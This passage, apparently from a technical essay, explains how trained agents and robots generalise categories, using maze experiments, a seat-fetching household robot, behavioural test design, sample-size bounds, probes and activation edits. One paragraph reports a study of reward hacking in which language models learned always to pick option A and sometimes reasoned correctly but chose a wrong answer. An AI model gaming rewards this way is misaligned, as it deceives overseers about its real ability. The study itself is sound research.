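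Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but the effect depended on the shape. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, also the colour of the walls, had the least influence of all the trained features. A rule that networks generalise by shape would have been wrong about both the diamonds and the yellow gem.

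The order of training had several effects:

- Earlier preferences persisted. Agents trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses still went for blue things and diamonds.
- A repeated feature blocked a new one. If an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses, its preference for red grew, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on red crosses.
- When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the stages could considerably change the final preferences. When they shared nothing, the order made little difference.

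Psychologists know the second effect from animal conditioning, where it is also called blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

### Latent policy gradients

The researchers then built a method, *latent policy gradients*, that predicts an agent's choices from a description of its training. It replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them.

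1. Describe each object by a list φ with one entry for each of the ten colours and shapes: 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if not.
2. Give the simulated agent ten latent weights, *w*, and calculate the value of an object as *v* = φ · *Sw*. The table of numbers *S* sets how quickly the agent comes to value each feature, called its *salience*, and how far training on one feature affects another.
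3. Convert the value into a choice. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability *P* = *e*ᵛ / (1 + *e*ᵛ).
4. Adjust *w* in small steps, each in the direction that most increases *P* + τ*h*(*P*). The first term is the chance of reward. In the second, *h*(*P*) = −*P* ln *P* − (1 − *P*) ln(1 − *P*) is largest when the agent is undecided, so it stops *v* from growing for ever. The steps die out as *v* approaches 1/τ.
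5. If there is a second stage, repeat step 4 with the new object, starting from the weights left by the first stage.
6. For a test with two objects, make the probabilities of reaching the first, the second and neither proportional to *e* to the power of the first value, *e* to the power of the second, and 1.

*S*, τ and the starting weight together contain 57 adjustable numbers, which the researchers fitted to the observed choices of many agents. They used the same 57 values for every agent and changed only the description of its training.

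An example with invented numbers shows why order matters. Crosses have a salience of 2, red and diamonds each have a salience of 1, and there are no effects between features. All weights start at 0 and τ is 0.5, so training on an object continues until its value reaches 2. If the agent trains on red crosses, the first step raises the weight for red by 0.25 and the weight for crosses by 0.5. Calculating the value multiplies each weight by its feature's salience again, so red contributes 0.25 and crosses 1. This ratio of 1 to 4 stays the same throughout training, so the final value of 2 consists of 0.4 for red and 1.6 for crosses.

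Now suppose the agent trains on red diamonds first. Red and diamonds each end up with a value of 1. When red crosses replace the diamonds, a red cross already has a value of 1 because it is red, so only 1 is left to learn. This remainder divides between red and crosses in the same ratio, and crosses gain only 0.8.

| Training (invented saliences) | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
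|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The last two agents saw the same objects in training, but in a different order. Given a choice between a black cross and a black diamond, the agent that trained on diamonds first picks the diamond 46 per cent of the time and the cross 37 per cent. The agent that trained on crosses first picks the cross 61 per cent of the time and the diamond 27 per cent.

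### How good the forecasts were

The researchers measured error by comparing the predicted probabilities with the observed frequencies, so a perfect prediction scores 0. The middle column below gives the average error on training sequences they had held back from fitting. For the last column, they fitted each method only to agents trained in one stage and used it to predict agents trained in two stages.

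| Prediction method | Held-back sequences | One stage to two |
|---|---|---|
| All three outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Last training stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| No effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Both stages, order ignored | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |

Knowing about the first stage improved the forecasts considerably, but adding the order of the stages helped only a little. The order effects are real but accounted for little of the overall variation, and the researchers suspect that their method does not yet capture them fully. Fitted to all the data, the method picked the more popular object in 87.7 per cent of pairs that were not near ties. That fell to 79.0 per cent when the researchers excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object, so part of the method's success comes from predicting when an agent will reach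 any object.

Part of the remaining error comes from adding up separate values for colour and shape. Even when the researchers fitted those values directly to each finished agent, the error was 0.125, but it was 0.092 when each colour-shape combination had its own score, so some agents probably valued particular combinations. This matters for seats because whether something is a seat may depend on several features together, none of which is decisive alone.

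The researchers also trained only one agent on each sequence. They argue that the many similar sequences partly make up for this, which seems reasonable for averages. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents differed after identical training, and no method that uses only a description of the training could have told them apart. All the evidence comes from one kind of maze, one learning algorithm and one network design.

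### From crosses to seats

Blocking may be the finding that carries over best. Suppose the designers train their robot on stools first and dining chairs later, because stools are easier to carry. Both have a firm, flat top at knee height. The robot would learn to value the flat top from the stools, and by the time it trained on chairs, that feature would already predict most of the reward. It might then learn little about backs and value the crate, which has the flat top too. Starting with chairs could lead the robot to value backs more, but it would still value the flat top, and it might be slow to accept stools.

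Language models can also keep using a shortcut after it stops working. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) reports on models trained on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A, so choosing A earned the same reward as solving the problem. On 135 new problems with the answers shuffled, one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent right, compared with 67 per cent for the same model trained on shuffled answers. Some larger models resisted the shortcut, but Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 per cent, so size alone did not predict the outcome.

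The biased models often kept their ability, as the CoinRun agent had. An automated judge found that in about two-thirds of the problems, a biased Qwen2.5-3B reasoned towards the correct answer but selected a wrong option. Mishra and colleagues then trained the models further with the answers shuffled. Some recovered, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A for about 84 per cent of questions on other subjects, a rough figure because the test had only 50 questions. Designers who train a robot with crates as seats and later correct it should still check for the old habit, particularly outside the rooms where they corrected it.

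The measured saliences apply only to that network and those pictures, which is why the agent could generalise by shape in one maze and by colour in another. Robots controlled by vision-language-action models also receive an instruction, which is another feature they can generalise by. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes findings that the instruction has little influence where the scene already determines what the robot will do. By contrast, *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes an experiment on the model π0.5 in which replacing the internal signal from one task's instruction with another's redirected the arm to the other task's object. The instruction "Bring a chair" might therefore influence the robot's choice more than the crate's flat top does in one model but not in another.

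A more basic obstacle is that the forecast depends on the list of features, φ. The researchers knew the maze's ten features because they had drawn them, but nobody has such a list for furniture. "Made for sitting" could enter the list only through visible substitutes, such as a back or a cushion, and a forecast can cover only the substitutes that someone thought to include.

### Questions for a planned training run

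Designers can use these findings before they have a formula that predicts which feature of furniture an agent will generalise by. The questions below are worth answering in writing before training starts, while the plan is still easy to change.

- What do all the rewarded objects have in common, apart from being seats? The list should include where they stand, what surrounds them and which direction the robot usually comes from, since the CoinRun agents learned a direction.
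- Which of these features are easiest to detect in the images the robot actually receives, after any shrinking or cropping?
- Which things outside the category share those features, and what fraction of training encounters will involve one? *When Listening Becomes Easier* notes that more data helps only if it adds the relevant variation, so another hundred houses without crates would not count.
- What has the robot already learned to value, and which of those features will the next stage repeat? Earlier jobs count as well as earlier stages of this one. A robot that spent a month stacking crates may arrive with a preference for them.
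- How well would a robot score if it used only the easiest feature? If a simple program that brings the nearest flat-topped object would do almost as well as the trained robot, a high score is weak evidence about seats.
- How many times will the designers repeat the run with a different seed? In the simplified maze, a run took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, and in the original about 40 hours, which is why Ramanauskas and Şimşek could train over 1,000 agents. A robotics team may be able to afford only one full run, but it could first train many small agents in a rough simulation of the same rooms. If those agents disagree about the crate, the plan does not determine the answer, and the full-sized robot's choice may come down to its seed.

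## Testing the learned category by behaviour

Designers can use a forecast to identify which features to worry about, but only the trained robot's behaviour shows which ones it uses. They have to test it on distinguishing cases, such as the crate, and record what it does. Ordinary testing seldom includes enough of these cases.

### A good score from the wrong concept

The designers sorted 200 objects, of which 40 were distinguishing cases, a much higher share than a robot would normally meet. Suppose that in everyday use these cases make up ten of every 1,000 encounters. One robot has learned the action-defined concept perfectly. Another has learned the intended category but has a poor camera, so it misjudges about 2 per cent of the easy objects.

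| | Learned "sittable" | Learned the category, poor camera |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in 1,000 everyday encounters | 990 | 980 |
| Correct on the 200 sorted objects | 160 | about 197 |
| Accepted, of 30 sittable non-members | 30 | 0 |
| Missed, of 10 folded or upturned chairs | 10 | 0 |

The first robot scores one percentage point higher than the second on the everyday test, although it accepts every crate it meets. On the 200 objects, the second robot scores higher. The last two rows show the first robot's overextension and underextension separately.

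### The procedure

1. List the features that were confounded in training. For the household robot these might be a firm, flat, knee-high top, a back, a place near the dining table, being made for sitting and being open to guests.
2. Find or build objects that have some of these features without the others. A crate has the flat top but was not made for sitting. A canvas deckchair was made for sitting but has no flat top. A dining chair in the hall separates the chair from its usual place.
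3. Match each sittable non-member with a member of similar size and weight, in a similar place, that the robot has seen about as often. A low stool would do for the crate. If the robot had seen stools daily and never a crate, it might avoid the crate because it was unfamiliar, and the designers could mistake this for a grasp of the category.
4. Confirm that the robot can perform the action on both. The designers could tell it to carry each one to a marked spot. If it drops half the crates, a preference for stools says little about seats.
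5. Offer the two together and record which one the robot brings. Then offer the non-member alone, and make doing nothing an acceptable response.
6. Score overextension and underextension separately. Keep a third count for trials in which the robot got stuck or dropped something.

The fifth step needs both parts because a choice between two objects shows only which one the robot prefers. A robot that accepts the crate as a seat may still bring the stool whenever both are available. With enough paired choices, the designers could calculate preference scores like those of the maze agents, but they would still need trials with a single object to find out which objects the robot accepts as seats.

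The instruction also has to make refusal correct when there is no suitable object. If there are six guests and five chairs, a robot told to "find something for the last guest" makes no mistake by bringing a crate, because the host may be glad of it. Bringing the crate is more clearly a mistake if the instruction is "Bring a proper seat, or nothing if there isn't one."

A robot may be unable to stay still, whatever it has learned about a category such as seats. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) describes a test of six trained versions of vision-language-action models in a simulator. The robots started from the same scene each time but received an empty, neutral, nonsensical, impossible or wrong-task instruction. In two versions of a model called GR00T, the instruction determined which task the robot carried out, but the robot started moving whatever the instruction was, even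 when the task was impossible. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction did not stop any of the six from moving.

The designers should therefore also run trials with a lamp alone and with a chair alone. If the robot brings the guest a lamp, its delivery of the crate is no longer good evidence about what it counts as a seat. Its refusal of the crate is not good evidence either if it also leaves the chair where it is, because even a robot that never moves would have an overextension rate of zero.

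Testing for underextension, where the robot fails to recognise some seats as seats, requires a separate set of objects. A deckchair is a good choice because a robot that relies on flat tops would probably pass it over. If an armchair fails the fourth step because it is too heavy for the robot, the failure reflects the limits of the robot's arm rather than its concept. Folded chairs are fair test objects only if the robot can unfold them or has some other way to indicate that it recognises them as seats.

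### How many objects are enough

Suppose that the robot refuses every crate, coffee table and upturned bin in the test. If its true error rate on such objects is *p*, and the *n* test cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 5 per cent and *n* at 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. A robot that wrongly accepted 5 per cent or more of such objects would therefore pass a 59-case test without error less than 5 per cent of the time. At least 59 error-free results are needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 5 per cent.

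| Errors observed | Independent cases needed to bound the rate below 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |

The 30 sittable non-members among the 200 objects are not enough. By the same formula, a robot that refused all 30 could still have an error rate as high as 9.5 per cent on such objects. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent would take 299 cases without an error. Underextension needs its own sample, and the ten folded or upturned chairs are too few, since the bound would be about 26 per cent even if the robot made no errors on them.

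The word "independent" matters as much as the number. A robot that accepts a particular crate on Monday will probably accept it on Tuesday, so 59 trials with one crate are close to a single case. If the designers try each of *k* objects *m* times, a common approximation for the number of independent cases is

*n*ₑ = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two trials on the same object. Ten objects tried 50 times each make 500 trials. With ρ at 0.9, they are worth about 11 independent cases.

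Different objects can also be nearly the same case. Fifty-nine crates from one manufacturer would mostly test whether the robot accepts that design. Even with a varied set, the bound covers only the kinds of object the designers chose from, and if they picked the objects by hand, those are the kinds they happened to think of. They could reduce this problem by photographing everything sittable in a random sample of homes and choosing the test objects from the photographs. The bound also applies only to the robot they tested, so if they retrain it, even on the same data with a new seed, they have to repeat the test.

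### Words extended to new objects

Most experiments on how far agents extend what they have learned have tested whether they apply it to new cases, not whether they hold back where it doesn't apply. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, trained an agent in a simulated 3D room to follow instructions such as "find a helicopter" and "lift a pencil". To find an object, the agent had to approach it and look at it without lifting it. To lift one, it had to raise it above half a metre and hold it there for two seconds. The agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When told to lift the other 12, including a bus, a keyboard and a vase, it did so with near-perfect accuracy.

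Each trial had one correct and one incorrect object, and lifting the incorrect one ended the episode without reward. The agent therefore had to know which object the noun referred to. But the verb "lift" applied equally well to every object in the set, so an agent with the broadest possible notion of a liftable thing would have got a perfect score. The experiment did not include an object that the agent could lift but that the word should not apply to.

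Hill and colleagues came closer to testing exclusion with an experiment on negation in the same room. The agent learned to follow instructions such as "find a ball" and "find a not ball", with one object in the room that fitted the instruction and one that did not. The researchers then tested it on "not" with eight nouns that it had only heard without "not". After training on the negation of six nouns, the agent was right 40 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. With 40 nouns it reached 60 per cent, and with 100 it reached 78 per cent. The researchers suspect that the agent trained on six had learned "not ball" as a label for the other training objects. An agent may therefore need many examples to learn even an exclusion that the instruction states. Learning that "seat" excludes crates is harder, because "bring a seat" does not mention crates.

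The 2019 paper also gives a reason to run the test on the moving robot instead of on photographs. On new combinations of colour and shape, a network that saw one still picture was right 80 per cent of the time, while an agent that could move and look around was right every time. The two had almost the same design, and Hill and colleagues credit the difference to the agent's more varied views.

*Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (Hill, Tieleman and colleagues, 2020) studied how an agent extends a word it has heard once. In the first part of each episode, the agent looked at three unfamiliar objects in turn and received a made-up name for each, such as "This is a dax". The objects then changed places, and the agent had to pick up the one named. In the version that tests categories, the second part used different objects of the same three kinds. If the first dax was a mug, for example,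 the agent had to pick up a different mug when asked for a dax.

The agent picked the right object about 55 per cent of the time when tested on kinds it had not met in training, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among the three objects. Training that required it to extend names in this way raised the figure to 88 per cent. If the agent either knew the answer or guessed evenly, it knew the answer in roughly 33 per cent of trials without that training and 82 per cent with it.

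Again, one of the three objects was always right. An agent that would call a dozen kinds of thing a dax could still choose correctly if the true dax was the best match in the room. Likewise, a robot that had learned "sittable" instead of "chair" would get every trial right if the room held a chair, a lamp and a curtain. Neither paper tested whether the agent would withhold a word when it should, for example in a room with a near miss and no dax. A later experiment could add such rooms and reward the agent for leaving everything alone.

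### A grasp at empty air

Current robot models sometimes pick up the wrong object for reasons that have little to do with categories. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny changes in where objects are placed. They built a version with larger changes and tested the vision-language-action models OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on it.

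One example from Zhou and colleagues starts with the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot took the soup. When they removed the dressing and put nothing in its place, the arm still went to the usual spot and closed on air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot still went for the dressing. They do not say how often each of these illustrative results occurred, but their scores for whole sets of tasks are consistent with them. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) gives the averages for OpenVLA.

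| Change to the task | OpenVLA's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 97.0% |
| Objects look different | 93.0% |
| Instruction reworded | 97.3% |
| Objects moved | 0.0% |
| Different object or action requested | 0.0% |

The last two rows suggest that the robot may hardly have used the bottle's appearance or the words at all, although the first three alone would suggest that it recognises a bottle in any colour and understands paraphrases. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this apparent robustness to memorised scenes and movements. A designer who tested the household robot only with repainted chairs and reworded requests could be misled in the same way.

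*RageVLA* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which the benchmark moves objects. The main scores come from swapping the places of objects, while a separate set of tasks shifts only the object that the robot should pick up, in small steps. On the shift tasks, OpenVLA and π0 fail once the shift exceeds 0.2 of an undefined unit, and π0.5 fails beyond 0.4. The difference matters for studying categories because a robot that returns to the old place after a swap may pick up the object now there, which looks like confusion about what the object is. If the same robot returns to the old place after a shift, it finds nothing there and grasps at air.

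Newer models do better. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports an average success rate of 45 per cent over swapped positions and redirected instructions for the model it introduces, compared with 11 per cent for π0.5. Results for the same model also vary between papers. For π0.5 on the set of tasks named after its objects, *Video Prediction Policy 2* lists 17 per cent success after a swap, while *HarnessPAI* (2026) reports 149 successes in 500 attempts, or 30 per cent. The 500 attempts consist of 50 at each of ten tasks, so they give a precise average for those tasks but much less information about how the model would do on others.

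### Three explanations for one crate

Suppose the household robot is asked for a seat and brings the crate by the front door. It may count crates as seats, it may have learned to fetch whatever is by the door, or it may bring something to sit on no matter what anyone asks for. Each explanation predicts different behaviour when the designers change one thing at a time.

| Change | Broad category | Remembered place | Ignored instruction |
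|---|---|---|---|
| Move the crate and leave its place empty | Brings the crate from its new place | Reaches for the empty place | Brings the crate from its new place |
| Put a lamp in the crate's place | Leaves the lamp | Brings the lamp | Leaves the lamp |
| Ask for the lamp, with the crate also in view | Brings the lamp | Brings the lamp from its usual place | Brings the crate |

Only a robot with a broad category brings the crate wherever it stands but brings the lamp only on request. The causes can also combine, which makes the pattern less clear. By these controls, the salad dressing example is poor evidence that the robot counts soup as dressing. The robot grasped at air, which suggests it was reaching for a remembered place, and its response to "xxx" suggests that the words had little influence.

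A request for a different object, such as the lamp, is a stronger control than a nonsense instruction such as "xxx", because it has a right answer. Given "xxx", a robot might reasonably fall back on the task it usually does in that scene. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that applies this principle by assigning different but feasible tasks in familiar scenes. The models often repeated the behaviour they had learned for the scene and chose objects they had seen often in training. The crate and the stool should therefore be about equally familiar.

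*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports the same failure in both simulated and real robots. When the instruction named a different object in view, every model tested mostly reached for the one it had learned to pick up in that scene. Behaviour alone cannot show whether such a robot failed to register the request or registered it without acting on it, but intervening inside the model can, as in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*.

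### Separating skill from choice

A robot can also fail a task because it is clumsy. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) built eight kinds of task in simulated homes and tested five robot models that had not trained on them. No model succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time on any kind of task. For the tasks about affordances, they also measured how much of the failure came from general difficulty with grasping.

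In one task, the robot has to pick up an object by the appropriate part. Told to "pick up the hot pan", for example, it should take the handle. For each object, people had marked a set of possible grasps as good or bad. A program found the five marked grasps nearest to the robot's own and counted a lift as correct if at least three of them were good. The best model, DreamZero, succeeded in 26.6 per cent of 500 scenes, and π0.5 in 19.4 per cent. Success roughly doubled when Guru and colleagues rescored the task to count any successful lift, whichever part the robot held.

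The pan poses the seat problem on a smaller scale. Gripping the rim lifts the pan as well as gripping the handle does, so a robot that has learned where it can hold things has no reason to prefer the handle. The two scores measure the robot's skill and its choice of grip separately, and in about half of the successful lifts it held the wrong part. The models did about as well when told to "pick up the pan" as when told to pick it up "by the handle", which suggests that the instruction had little effect on where they gripped. The robot may have made some of the correct grasps only because they were the easiest to reach.

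Guru and colleagues kept only scenes in which a planning program with full knowledge of the scene could complete the task. This rules out impossible scenes, but it does not show that the learned models have the skill. A designer testing the household robot also needs the fourth step of the procedure, in which the robot itself carries the crate and the stool.

Their records from a cluttered picking task also show why failures need separate counts. They watched 611 attempts by three models and sorted them by hand:

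| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Picked up the right object | 92 |
| Touched or grasped the wrong object | 157 |
| Touched no object | 177 |
| Reached the right object but failed to grasp it | 159 |
| Aimed for the right object but hit another on the way | 26 |

A success rate of 15 per cent would not distinguish between the four kinds of failure. Only the 157 wrong-object attempts could be errors about which object to take, and in some of those the gripper only touched a neighbouring object. Choosing the wrong object became a leading cause of failure as the scenes grew more crowded. The designers should therefore test the crate both in a bare room and among other furniture, and compare results only within each setting.

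The AI models that Guru and colleagues tried for scoring the recordings did badly, and the best averaged about 52 per cent agreement with the human labels. Gemini 3.1 labelled 257 attempts as wrong-object, including 126 of the 157 that really were, so about half of those labels were mistaken. A designer who relied on it could badly overestimate how often the robot chose the wrong object. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 identified only 12 of the 92 successes. Designers would do better to score the recordings themselves, or have the simulator check which object moved, until a model has matched human labels on a sample from their own test.

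### Hiding the name

Some robots use a language model to decide what to do with an object. The model may classify a chair as something to sit on because it has learned to associate the word "chair" with sitting, or because it can infer this from the chair's shape and material. These two methods lead to different errors. A model that relies on the word association may fail to recognise a stool of unusual design as a seat, while one that relies only on shape and material would accept a crate as one.

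Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AFFORDANCE 20Q*, tested the second kind by hiding what the object was. Each model is given eight possible affordances, such as "conduct heat" or "pierce through", and has to choose the target one. Before choosing, it can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the hidden object's physical properties, such as whether it is made of metal. The benchmark has 1,009 games, with 454 objects and 59 affordances. The best of 15 language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, won 45.9 per cent of the games, and people won 64.2 per cent of the games they tried. A baseline that asked a fixed list of 20 common questions and chose according to the answers won 24.8 per cent, about the same as several of the smaller models.

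When Jiang and colleagues gave models the object's name and let them choose straight away, the models chose correctly in 54.6 to 75.6 per cent of 295 games, far more often than in the same games with the name hidden. This gap reflects questioning skill as well as memory, because a model that isn't given the name must ask good questions to discover the object's properties. Jiang and colleagues found that the questions yielded little new information after about the fifth turn. A cleaner comparison would give the model a full list of properties in one condition and the name in the other.

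Two checks support the claim that the game tests reasoning from properties. Even in games they had won, four models could name the hidden object at most 9.2 per cent of the time. Jiang and colleagues also altered 30 games so that, for example, a bladed tool became soft and flexible. The models seldom acted as if the altered tool could still do what the ordinary one does. The sample is small, however, and one of the four models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made this mistake in five of the 30 games.

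A high score in this game would not show that a model can identify the things the designers mean by a seat. Jiang and colleagues left out affordances that depend on context, such as serving as a gift, and the correct answer always concerns what the object can do. For the household robot, a more useful test would compare the model's answers with and without the object's name. The designers could describe the crate once as "a rigid plastic box with a flat top at knee height" and once as "a storage crate", and ask each time whether it is a proper seat for a guest. If the model accepts the first description and refuses the second, its refusal depends on being told that the object is a crate, so it will wrongly accept the crate whenever the robot's camera fails to identify it. If the model accepts both, the name has not helped it exclude the crate.

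### When the answer changes with the situation

The intended category may depend on who is asking, so the designers might want to test whether the robot's judgement changes with the situation. *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (Farzulla, 2026) shows how easily such a test can mislead. In the first version, from March, models that describe pictures in text took on seven roles, such as a chef, a child and a wheelchair user, and listed the objects in an image and their uses. Farzulla measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of words they shared by the number that appeared in either. The average overlap was 0.095, and Farzulla treated the remainder, about 90 per cent, as the share that depended on context.

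In September, Farzulla withdrew this interpretation. In the main dataset, 363 of 3,213 usable records contained an empty list, 307 of them for the chef role, and the program had counted every comparison with an empty list as zero overlap. Without the empty lists, the average overlap rose to 0.121. That is still low, but the seven prompts differed in the questions they asked as well as in their roles.

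The revised paper adds an experiment with a baseline. Two models each saw 48 new images in four roles, with two wordings of the same question and two random seeds, giving 16 answers per image from each model. Farzulla converted the answers to vectors and measured the average distance between them, where 0 means no difference.

| What changed between two answers | Qwen3.5-9B | LLaVA 13B |
|---|---|---|
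| The role | 0.315 | 0.284 |
| The wording | 0.300 | 0.311 |
| Only the random seed | 0.295 | 0.341 |

For Qwen, changing the role made slightly more difference than changing the seed, but its lead over rewording was too small to be clear. For LLaVA, changing the role made less difference than either. The experiment covered only four roles and did not check whether any reported use was correct, so it doesn't show that roles have no effect. Experimenters need to know how much answers differ when the context stays the same before they can treat a difference between two answers as evidence of context dependence.

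The household robot needs the same baseline. If it offers the crate to a teenager and not to a grandparent, it may have learned something about who can use a low, hard seat, or it may bring the crate on about half of all requests regardless of the guest. The designers can distinguish these explanations by repeating each request with the same guest and with a different wording before they change the guest. They should count trials in which the robot did nothing separately, as Farzulla now does with empty answers, because freezing does not necessarily mean that the robot classified the crate as unsuitable. Farzulla also counts each image once, however many pairs of answers it yields, and the designers should do the same with each crate.

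## Checking whether the model represents the distinction and uses it

Well-controlled trials can show that the household robot groups seats too broadly, but not whether its network fails to distinguish crates from chairs or the robot doesn't use that distinction when it chooses. In the second case, more labelled pictures of crates would only teach the network a distinction it already represents. To find out which is true, the designers have to measure the network's internal activity and then alter it.

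### Reading the distinction with a probe

As an image passes through a network, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that the designers train on these numbers while leaving the network itself unchanged. The usual kind is linear and calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Here, *p* would be the probability that the object in view was made for sitting. A4D's affordance axis works in much the same way, except that its direction comes from phrases.

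A probe trained on chairs and lamps could score well by detecting flat tops. The designers should instead train it only on objects that a guest could sit on, half of them made for sitting, and photograph them all in the same places. Even then, a high score can be misleading, as these invented results show.

| What the designers test | Correct |
|---|---|
| New photographs of the training objects | 97% |
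| The same, after shuffling the labels between objects before training | 94% |
| 20 types of object absent from training | 75% |
| The same 20 types, with a probe on the raw image | 70% |

The second row shows that the probe can memorise an arbitrary label for each object, so the 97 per cent is weak evidence that the network represents seats. The third row is better evidence. Counting each type once, the probe got 15 of 20 right, which guessing would achieve about 2 per cent of the time. But a probe that never used the network got 14, so almost all the information the first probe used was already in the picture. Probing the vision network as it was before robot training would be a useful further baseline, because it would show whether that training strengthened or weakened the distinction.

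A probe can fail even when the model represents the distinction. Suppose two activations matter, and chairs produce (1, 1) or (−1, −1) while crates produce (1, −1) or (−1, 1). These activations distinguish chairs from crates perfectly, but no straight line puts more than three of the four points on the correct side. A larger, nonlinear probe could separate them, but it could also memorise the labels more easily, which makes the comparison with shuffled labels more important. A probe may also fail because the designers chose the wrong layer or used too few objects.

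### Parts and uses in vision networks

Many robots start from a vision network already trained on a huge number of pictures. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models*, examined what such networks represent about affordances. They distinguished the parts of an object that make an action possible from the places where someone would touch the object to perform it.

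For the parts, they trained linear probes to mark the regions of an object that offer each of seven affordances. Networks that an earlier study had ranked higher for how well they capture 3D shape did better. Adding estimates of depth and surface direction especially helped CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, but barely helped DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone. Activations in the DINO family separated an object into parts such as handles, rims and blades.

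Zhang and colleagues then took DINO's activations for a patch of a mug's handle and looked for patches elsewhere with similar activations. In views that showed only ring-like shapes, every ring matched, whatever its material or colour. When the whole objects were visible, rings that did not belong to a cup matched much less closely. If designers trained a probe for chair backs on close-ups, it might therefore fail on whole chairs, even if the network represents backs in both.

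For the uses, they studied Flux, a network that generates pictures. They instructed a version of it to edit a photograph, for example by adding a hand to hold a knife, and recorded which parts of the photograph the network internally linked to the verb. Those parts usually matched the place of contact, even in some cases where the edit failed. Maps of these links scored 0.271 on a standard measure of overlap with reference maps, where 1 is a perfect match. Combining them with DINO's parts raised the score to 0.326, compared with 0.372 for LOCATE, a system trained for the task with weak labels.

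The intended category of seats differs from both kinds of information. Information about parts would separate many chairs from crates, because most chairs have backs, but it would be less useful for stools. A map for "sit" should include the lid of a crate as well as the seat of a chair. Evidence that a network represents affordances is therefore only weak evidence that it represents what the designers mean by a seat, so the designers still need a probe for that category.

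### Readable but unused

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the distinction can be decoded from the model's activations, not that the model uses it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, linear probes identified the requested object almost perfectly from the activations of two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Yet in the simulated trials, the models went for the scene's usual object 86.5 and 96.5 per cent of the time, respectively.

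The probes read the activations for the words of the instruction, which name the object, so a classifier given the raw words would presumably have done just as well. The result shows that robot training had not erased the name, but not that the models had connected it with anything in view. Training had also changed how the activations in π0.5's middle layers were organised, from clustering by requested object to clustering mainly by scene.

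Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, report a similar gap. A linear probe could identify the kind of prompt from the late layers of five models with over 99 per cent accuracy. But when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 trials.

To find out whether the robot's choice depends on a distinction, the designers have to change its activations and watch what the robot does. They might record activations while the robot faces a chair and insert them while it faces a crate. Since any disturbance can alter behaviour, they should also try inserting activations from a second crate and making a random change of the same size.

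### The maze network's cheese channels

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of this method. The researchers studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese near the upper right corner. They first tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged, and it reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. They could predict its choice 82.4 per cent of the time from three distances, such as that from the fork to the cheese, so the agent appeared to pursue both goals and to favour the cheese when the cheese was near.

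They then looked about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. They identified 11 channels by eye that had high values at the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the values in them with values from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly through the cheese's position, but they also carried other information.

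Mini and colleagues also removed the cheese and set a single number in one channel to a high value, as if cheese were at that spot. The agent often went there. To measure how well this worked, they took the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to the spot, *p*₁ to *pₙ*, and calculated

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(1/*n*).

In mazes 13 squares wide, the average probability per move was 0.647 with one channel and 0.695 with all 11. These figures are not success rates. At 0.647 per move, an agent would follow a ten-move path without deviating only about 1 per cent of the time, although it could wander and still arrive. The agent would also have taken some of these paths without the edit, because they lie on the way to the corner. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more strongly than any edit did, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers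 had not found.

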